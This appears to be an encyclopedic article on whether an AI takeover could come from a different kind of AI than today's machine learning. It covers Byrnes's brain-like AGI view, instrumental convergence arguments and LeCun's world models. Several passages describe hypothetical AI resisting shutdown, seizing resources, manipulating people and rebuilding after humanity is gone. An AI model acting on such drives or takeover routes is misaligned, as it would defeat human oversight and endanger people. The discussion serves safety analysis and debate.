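# Whether a robocalypse could come from a different kind of AI than today's machine learning

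## What would count as a different kind of AI

In debates about AI safety, a robocalypse is a takeover in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, and humanity either dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. Economists have used the word for the milder prospect of mass unemployment. *Robocalypse Now* (Autor and Salomons, 2017) examines whether rising productivity threatens employment. Mass unemployment would be serious, but it is a separate subject because people could lose most paid work to machines and still decide what the machines are used for.

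Many people who accept that an AI takeover could happen one day doubt that today's AI could cause it. The economist Wim Naudé takes this view in *AI's current hype and hysteria could set the technology back by decades* (2019), an article mostly about jobs and productivity. Naudé grants that unexpected progress could still lead to a robocalypse, but adds that "it will have to come from a different kind of AI." Naudé says that what people currently call AI is big data and machine learning, which is "essentially correlation analysis, looking for patterns in data".

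Whether a robocalypse could come from a different kind of AI depends a good deal on what "different" means. A chatbot with a new kind of memory would differ from today's systems, and so would a machine that runs on hand-written logic and has never processed a data set. Classifying such systems requires knowing how today's are made.

### How developers make today's systems

The systems at issue are large language models (LLMs) and the software around them. An LLM is a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure the error in its output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Most leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

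The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −ln p(true token)

If the probability a model gives to the correct next word rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose one word follows a phrase three times in four and another word follows it once in four. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give an average loss of 0.56, while an even split gives 0.69. Giving the more common word a probability of 0.99 raises the average loss to 1.16, because the loss is so large when the other word appears. According to the *International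 AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Developers then train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write out the solutions beforehand. Developers also train models to produce a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps before the answer. According to the *International AI Safety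 Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

Ordinary software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model as new input, and keeps notes in files. With enough of this software, the system becomes an agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines by the capabilities of perception, planning, memory and execution. The model's weights normally don't change during use, so the agent has to store whatever it learns while working in its notes.

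### Learning from reward, and planning

Reinforcement learning is older than LLMs and can do without human examples altogether. A learner acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happens, and the learner changes so as to score higher. The clearest demonstration came from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of a game and a network with random weights, and had it play against itself. For a board position s, the network computes a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the final outcome (v):

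(p, v) = f(s)

Before each move the program searches. It plays out many continuations in a branching tree, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as likely, or that have led to promising positions. The search yields a new set of move probabilities, π, usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

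loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term pulls the outcome estimate towards the real result. The term with π pulls the network's guesses towards what the search found, and the remainder keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But the achievement was narrow, because Silver and colleagues had to train a separate network for each kind of game.

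AlphaZero could plan because it had the rules of the game and could work out exactly which board would follow from a move. Outside games, nobody supplies such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that plans without being given them. MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state. A learned "dynamics function" takes that state and a possible action, and computes the next internal state and the immediate reward. From each state, the network also computes move probabilities and an expected outcome, as in AlphaZero. During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead and is trained only to get the rewards, outcomes and moves right, so its internal state need not resemble the board or the screen.

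MuZero uses a minimal world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Planning helped much less on Atari than at Go. Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per decision, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there.

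### What "correlation analysis" fits

The phrase best fits an older picture of machine learning. Eric Siegel, of the conference series Predictive Analytics World, describes the standard case: people label many photographs, and the machine learns from them to recognise the labelled objects. With the right data, it becomes very good at that task. In 2019 Naudé could write that AI innovation was overwhelmingly in visual systems, ultimately for driverless cars.

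Pretraining recognisably descends from this. Its loss measures how well the network has learned which tokens go with which contexts, and it needs an enormous amount of human-made data. A critic who means that the training signal rewards only the prediction of recorded data is right about pretraining. But that description doesn't settle what a network has to build internally to reduce the loss, or whether that can include knowledge of causes.

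The later stages of training fit less well. Training on human preferences still uses a collection of human judgments, but in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the data are the model's own attempts and the signal is whether they worked. AlphaZero used no human games. It needed a great deal of data (5,000 processors generated its practice games), but all of it recorded the consequences of its own moves.

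AlphaZero also poses a problem for Naudé's wording because it is machine learning and appeared a year and a half before the article. Either "a different kind of AI" means something outside machine learning, or some of what would make it different already existed when the article was published.

### Degrees of difference

Proposed successors depart from today's systems by very unequal amounts. Roughly, they fall into four groups.

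| Degree of difference | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new component | Developers attach something to the same trained network | A memory file or a search tool for an LLM |
| A new architecture | The wiring of the network; training still adjusts weights to reduce a loss | The transformer, in 2017 |
| A new learning algorithm, still machine learning | The rule by which experience changes the system | A machine version of whatever the human cortex does |
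| Something outside machine learning | The source of ability: people write it in, or copy it from a brain | A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions |

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander drew much the same scale as a family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022 and chain-of-thought models from 2024. Alexander asks how recent a common ancestor today's LLMs would have with AGI, meaning AI that can do everything capable people can do. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun places the split at the LLM, so AGI would still use deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a very different learning algorithm. In *Foom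 & Doom 1*, he accepts that it would count as machine learning but objects to calling it "just" another flavour. Naudé's version, taken literally, goes further than any of these because it rules out machine learning altogether.

The boundaries between kinds of AI are blurry, and one of them may already be shifting. If a paradigm is a family of systems that share a learning method and a source of ability, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is hard to place. Models trained this way still use the transformer architecture, and people still call them LLMs. But a model that gets much of its skill from trial and error resembles AlphaZero in a way that the text predictors of 2020 did not.

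Arguments on this subject tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether today's systems can reach AGI, whether something else could, and which of them could take over. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, and is more alarmed as a result, because Byrnes expects their successor to be both more capable and harder to control. Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI must be far off, because the wait depends on how new the paradigm has to be. Reaching AGI is also different from being able to take over. A system could do nearly any job a person can do and have no tendency to seize control, while one that lacks some ordinary human abilities could still be good enough at hacking and persuasion to take over. Naudé expects a robocalypse only from a different kind of AI because the present kind is "not really intelligent". Concluding from this that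 present AI could not take over requires an account of what would make an AI dangerous.

### The argument from goals

The best-known account, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is older than LLMs. It begins with a chess-playing robot and argues that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This behavior would follow from its goal of playing chess and would require no malice. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has reason to stay on. Changing its goal would lead to less chess later, so it has reason to protect the goal. More energy and more computers would help it play chess, as they help with nearly everything.

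Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* and developed it at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

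The argument does not assume a particular architecture. In a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that it made no difference whether the builders used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But it does matter what the system can represent and do. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess but does not resist being shut down, because its only actions are moves and its search contains only board positions. The argument applies to a system with aims in the wider world, a model of that world that includes its own shutdown, and some means of preventing that shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that LLMs are not particularly agentic by themselves, but that adding software to turn their plans into actions can produce a system that behaves agentically.

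Philosophers have since tested the argument. Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, which limits the predictions. The predictions are better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents a takeover would involve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a more doubtful analysis by Gallow, in which random desires only bias agents towards certain choices and do not make self-preservation more likely than not.

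Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A takeover requires an agent that wants power enough to disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that many agents would. The usual examples of goals gone wrong come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand morality far better than these systems do. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

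One good answer in a chat window is weak evidence of what an agent would do over thousands of steps with real tools. Thorstad's reply is also narrower than Omohundro's argument, which applies to any architecture. The reply relies on the moral understanding that LLMs acquire from human text, so it would not apply to a learner built like AlphaZero that acted in the wider world with only a score to guide it.

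## The view that the danger lies in an undiscovered, brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects roughly this kind of learner, one that is free to act in the world and guided by a score. He calls it brain-like AGI, meaning an AI that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a post about the latest revision of his online course, describes the brain as running a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. MuZero is distantly related, since it also plans with a learned model. Byrnes notes that MuZero would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Such a system's goals ultimately come from its reward function, and he thinks nobody knows how to write one that would make the system care whether people live.

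Ten or twenty years ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone, was the best-known advocate of an earlier version of this scenario. In his version, a small team with little computing power would build an AI that improved itself from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within days, weeks or months. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of the people who now work on AI alignment, safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence, and many find the older scenario faintly comic. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he defends most of it. His main change is that the AI doesn't need to improve itself to advance that quickly.

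The defence starts from Byrnes's belief that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, no matter what data, further training or surrounding software developers add. He states this without argument and says everyone will find out soon enough. Much of the defence would hold even if he is wrong. A much better algorithm could exist whether or not LLMs reach superintelligence first, and if LLM agents discovered it, Byrnes would still want to know what happens afterwards. But he also expects the new AI to arrive in a world much like today's, and that expectation depends on LLMs stalling.

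### One design for every job

On this view, LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that lets a mind work out for itself how to do something new. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example that people can write a business plan, found a firm and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without an outside intelligence assigning the next task. The AI of 2025 could do parts of this while humans kept the project on track. One reader objected that hardly any humans would pass such a test. Byrnes replied that he meant the example to show how much more capable AI could become, not to define AGI.

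Byrnes expects that nobody will need to do development work for each new use of AI. Economists tend to assume that people will do this work, and LLM enthusiasts that AI will eventually do it for them. Humans already learn new jobs without such work. Their eight billion brains share more or less one design, and a person who wants to go into industrial design can learn it without anyone running a research project first. Someone given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours.

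One commenter saw little practical difference here, since an AI that designs its own training for each new job ends up able to do the job, which is good enough if the training is quick and cheap. Byrnes doubts that it would be. To run a restaurant, an LLM might need a huge collection of emails from successful restaurateurs, or a simulated restaurant to practise in. No human owner has needed either, and for some jobs the data don't exist.

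### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he considers "the secret sauce of human intelligence". It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that nobody yet understands the cortex's learning algorithm, because someone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks, reasons and founds companies, and people have built only toy simulations so far.

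That is a good argument that something remains to be discovered, but it doesn't show that a few people could discover it and turn it into a working AI. That would require the algorithm to be fairly simple. Byrnes cites the layout of the cortex and the size of the genome as evidence that it is.

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of Byrnes's course that he last revised in January 2026, presents the argument from the brain's layout. Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain starts life like a neural network with random weights. This portion includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up another 10%. In his view, these regions would at first send out signals of no use to the body and become useful only by learning. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth and supply the basic drives.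 Genes would still provide the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns, so the brain would not start as a blank slate.

An algorithm that learns from scratch isn't necessarily simple. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still meet his definition. The algorithm would be simple only if cortical uniformity also held, meaning that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. This idea is popular in neuroscience, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes feels strongly that it is right and offers one suggestive argument. The three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the six-layered parts, as they might if one algorithm ran everywhere with different settings. Different algorithms are harder to connect this way, since a program that sorts lists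 couldn't be changed gradually into one that solves logic puzzles and remain useful at every step. Byrnes treats the rest of the debate as outside his subject.

A critic commenting on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay with a similar thesis, pointed out that different parts of the brain do different jobs, and that the layout is much the same from person to person and even across species. The reply cited regions that had taken over jobs not normally theirs. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that handles hearing, that part learned to process sight, and in some blind people the visual cortex processes echoes. A shared layout is also compatible with a uniform learning algorithm, since the same inputs normally arrive at the same places.

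Newborns offer another test, because a cortex that learns from scratch should not direct useful behaviour at birth. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes warns that such studies are hard to trust. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, would reject Byrnes's hypothesis altogether, because they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the brain. Other opponents speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that a baby starts with a network that evolution has already trained.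 If either group is right, human ability depends on a lot of inherited detail, and someone who copied only the learning rule would not get a human-level mind.

The genome limits how detailed the brain's inborn design can be. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so genes can't specify each one and must hold something more like rules for growing and adjusting them. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and that people with the resulting brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

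Still, 750 megabytes is a high limit. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* remarked that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate, hard-to-find innovations. Another suspected that evolution had compressed its instructions so heavily that they would look like noise. Byrnes agrees that nobody will reach AGI by reading the genome. He puts less weight on its size than on uniformity and on how much brain machinery an AGI could do without, such as the part that controls the exact sequence of muscle contractions for vomiting.

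Another objection was that brains don't invent anything without an upbringing. Children imitate adults for years, and one commenter knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human company. A simulated cortex might therefore fail because nobody had raised it, even if the theory behind it were correct. Byrnes accepted the logic and changed his wording. But he pointed out that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and argued that an LLM whose training data contained no grammatical language would never do this. A reader responded with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which artificial agents developed a simple language of their own. Byrnes replied that those agents did not learn by imitation, so they have almost nothing in common with LLMs. If anything, the experiment is a small example of the kind of learning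 he has in mind.

### Whether machine learning has already found it

Engineers may have found the cortex's method without recognising it. A critic of *Foom & Doom 1* quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic also pointed to RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, network designs that differ from the transformer and match its performance without substantially beating it. If several designs perform about equally well, perhaps the design hardly matters and most of the gains come from scale. A second reader concluded instead that the limit may come from the general approach these designs share. That seems right, if incomplete. All of these networks learn to predict text by adjusting weights, so we can't learn much from comparing them about a learning rule that works in some other way.

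"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the two gained different amounts from the same increase in size. Byrnes infers that we can learn nothing about a very different learning algorithm from the scaling curves for today's LLMs.

A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex, roughly like a transformer, builds a predictive model of the world. On this view, LLMs lack counterparts to the rest of the brain, and AGI will be an LLM with some parts added. Byrnes thinks the missing piece is in the cortex. AI researchers already know the brain's other tricks, such as feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help. While the workings of the cortex remain unknown, neither side can show that it is right,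 and Byrnes's argument also depends on what the unknown algorithm will be like.

### One gaming graphics card

Byrnes thinks that an AGI as capable and as fast as a person could run on a single gaming graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) he put the odds at 75% that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end card of the time, would be enough. Yudkowsky had gone much further and suggested that human ingenuity might eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995. Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit and counts its signals, starting from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

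10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, for each signal. Byrnes picks 1, partly because one plausible account of what synapses do comes down to a few simple logical operations. This lowers the top of the range to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³. By his figures, the card also has enough memory. He thinks a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, and the card has 24.

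Byrnes then reduces the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. Simulating neurons would be like simulating the calculator, whereas engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs, but a perfectly faithful imitation strained a 3-gigahertz machine. These analogies make a large reduction believable but don't establish the factor of 100, which Byrnes admits he states "without justification".

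A commenter on the same post thought the comparison was too favorable to the graphics card, because the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, while the brain's signals are sparse, with few connections active at any moment. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts for human-level AGI was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

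*Foom & Doom 1* applies the one-card estimate to training an AGI from scratch as well as running one, but the support for the training estimate is weaker. Byrnes expects training to need a thousandth of the compute, or total calculation, that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He again bases his estimate on the brain, which trains itself just by running for a few decades. The ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for LLMs, and in 2023 he had no good explanation for the difference.

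Byrnes's numbers fit together only loosely. He says that training on one card might take many months, but at the speed he gives for an RTX 4090, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years. He thinks researchers would really use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which could finish in a little over three weeks, close to the "couple weeks" he predicts. Even if his estimate were 100 times too low, about a thousand such chips could do the training in the same time, and a well-funded start-up could rent them.

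### From impressive to superhuman

Byrnes expects that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, "maybe 0–30 person-years", or at most a year for thirty researchers. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which LLM-based systems speed up AI research, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

The estimate depends heavily on when Byrnes starts counting, and it is so small partly because he leaves out the hard early work. He doesn't think the algorithm will be easy to develop, and people have already worked on it for decades. He starts counting when the algorithm does something that makes many people take it seriously as a route to AGI, which now means something LLMs can't do. Until then, it could be as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, a technique with a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters. Every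 improvement in LLMs therefore means that the algorithm will be closer to AGI when he starts counting.

The other part is a comparison with AlphaZero. LLMs get most of their power from imitation learning, which means copying recorded behaviour. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that this gives them a lot of ability quickly but then leaves them near the limit of what people already know. AlphaZero started from random moves. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but it can then far surpass every human with little more than extra training. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AGI. Developers could then give it more simulated neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. He thinks anyone who expects slow progress at this point has to name an obstacle that would allow impressive work but still keep the system below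 superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post at length, argues that the first working versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain, and that finding algorithms efficient enough to close that gap would take a while. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also reads the history of games differently. Computers took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, and they played quite well with the help of human games and rules of thumb long before they were superhuman. From the training curves of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly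 superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That is a substantial increase, but a large company could still supply it for a method that trains on ten chips.

The reader who imagined 20 innovations also argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so a partial copy of the brain should be partly intelligent. It might be an AGI that costs a fortune to run, or one that matches an unskilled worker, and its developers would have years of work ahead of them. Byrnes answers that the missing parts would also stop the system from doing anything impressive, so those years would come before the point from which he starts counting. Another reader supported him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

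A commenter who had spent years in a laboratory that models the cortex hoped that such systems would "learn badly before they learn well", and that watching one improve would make the danger clear. Byrnes agrees that there is a clumsy stage, but thinks it is already happening in research models that hardly anyone notices. He also thinks researchers are already using this stage to make the algorithms run efficiently on ordinary chips.

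Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with the old one. He thinks a brain-like system that had also imitated a lot of human text would be useful sooner, and progress would look more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. A device in her head that made her repeat his words in similar situations would not help her learn. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's behaviour, whether or not that is called imitation, and that developers would find some way to use the data. Both are arguing from intuition about a system that doesn't exist.

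The history of LLMs counts against Byrnes's view. Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of how they work, yet it took years of research to make them as good as they are. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes calls the usual story of a long series of algorithmic improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the reason is that LLMs need huge amounts of data and compute, which brain-like AGI would not. This reply depends on his estimate of how much compute brain-like AGI would need. He also expects that anyone who gets stuck can consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which should become much easier to use once the outline is clear. Greenblatt finds this possible but unlikely.

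### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Takeoff is the transition from modest general ability to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks it will last two years at most, counting from when the new method still seems irrelevant to AGI. He doesn't rule out zero years, because a single training run might produce the first impressive system and the first superintelligence in the same week.

People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect AI to speed up its own development. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

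rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. On the LLM-based view, improvement is difficult and gets harder, but automated researchers add effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm. Dividing recalcitrance by a thousand speeds up improvement as much as multiplying effort by a thousand, so a small team could make progress that would otherwise take a huge number of automated researchers.

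Byrnes differs here from Yudkowsky, who strongly emphasized AI becoming much better than people at AI research. Byrnes thinks any AI with that skill would get it from an ability that extends to every other field, so the critical step would already be over. He imagines a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, running at enormous speed and sharing their thoughts. They could certainly design even better AI, but by then it would hardly matter. They might not be able to answer a question about cryptocurrency at first, but they could spend a day reading and experimenting, which at their speed would be months or years of thought, and come back with a deeper understanding than any human expert.

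On this account, a takeover is likely because superintelligence would appear suddenly. It would find unsecured computers, untapped profits and people whom nobody had yet learned to manipulate. Byrnes thinks one system could use these openings to overpower all its rivals. He thinks a few weaker generations of AI beforehand would not prevent this, because at least one step between generations would still be big enough to allow a takeover.

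Low hardware requirements also weaken the common reassurance that an AI would need people to keep the power on. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that electricity grids would fail within days if humanity disappeared. Byrnes asked readers to imagine one human-level AI on a chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, using them to scavenge more chips and build more robots. The commenter conceded that an AI in this position could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. But Byrnes acknowledged in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that this scenario would basically fail if every robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

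One reader complained that the post gives reasons for its less controversial claims but relies on intuition for the startling ones. This complaint is mostly fair for the takeoff figures. Byrnes presents them as guesses that follow from the simple core, which is itself inferred from a brain that nobody understands. Greenblatt acknowledges that Byrnes may be withholding some of his reasons because they would be dangerous to publish. That would be responsible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check them.

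Greenblatt estimates about a 3% chance of an extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. Two weeks is much shorter than the two years Byrnes allows, so the 3% doesn't apply to most of what Byrnes predicts. Greenblatt estimates perhaps a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and he thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility. He counts the enormous investment in AI as weak evidence for a slower takeoff, since Yudkowsky's scenario gave no reason to expect such investment.

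### When it might arrive

Byrnes is least sure about the date. In 2025 he wrote "probably 5 to 25 years". He argued that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that the next method would not have to wait for anyone to build huge data centres or train a new generation of engineers. He doubted that it would take less than five years, based on his own sense of where researchers were. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* repeats the range and adds that it might take more or less time.

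One reader thought the early part of that range seemed hasty and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years if LLMs stall. The reader argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one. Nor would LLMs stalling after impressive results prove that only one simple insight is missing. Another commenter replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. About 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which may be roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost some $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 in 2030. Even so, this commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLM progress stalls.

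## The view that a different architecture is needed and can be made safe

Byrnes fears the next kind of AI because nobody knows what its reward function should contain. Other prominent researchers want to replace today's systems with something different, and most expect the replacement to be easier to control. Yann LeCun wants machines that plan with a learned model of the physical world, within limits that their designers specify. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, want agents that learn from their own experience for as long as they run. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

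### LeCun's six modules

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI Labs. In the slides for his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager does.

Part of his answer is that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. He estimates that an LLM trains on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and their two million optic nerve fibres each carry roughly a byte a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison counts bytes rather than information, and each moment of vision is usually much like the one before. But it shows that video could supply as much raw data as all that text.

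The other part concerns how a system decides what to do. In LeCun's view, an LLM agent goes straight from a situation to an action, with no way of predicting the action's consequences. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, proposes an alternative with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. A world model predicts the states that a proposed series of actions would lead to. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. An actor proposes actions and revises them to lower the predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

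The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers write and learning does not change. LeCun suggests it could include pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity, and pleasure in human company. TC is the critic, which learns from memory to predict future intrinsic cost. A robot with a little charge left is not yet "hungry", but its critic can learn to predict that it soon will be.

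Planning every action this way would be slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. So LeCun adds a reactive mode, in which a separate network produces an action immediately. The agent trains this network on the results of its own planning, so a skill that at first required planning becomes automatic.

Much of this was only a sketch. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed things still to define, including how to train the critic, design the configurator and use the memory. LeCun and his colleagues have since worked mainly on the world model.

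### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks that predicting the next frame, the obvious way to learn a world model from video, wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. A driver needs to know where the other cars are going but not where each leaf on a roadside tree will be. A network that has to output a single picture also tends to produce a blurry average when several futures are possible. Today's video generators make sharp footage, so blur is no longer much of an objection, but sharp footage isn't necessarily a good basis for planning.

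LeCun's method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and does the same for the next frame. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, given the action taken in between:

loss = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖²

Because the loss compares representations, the encoder can leave out the leaves.

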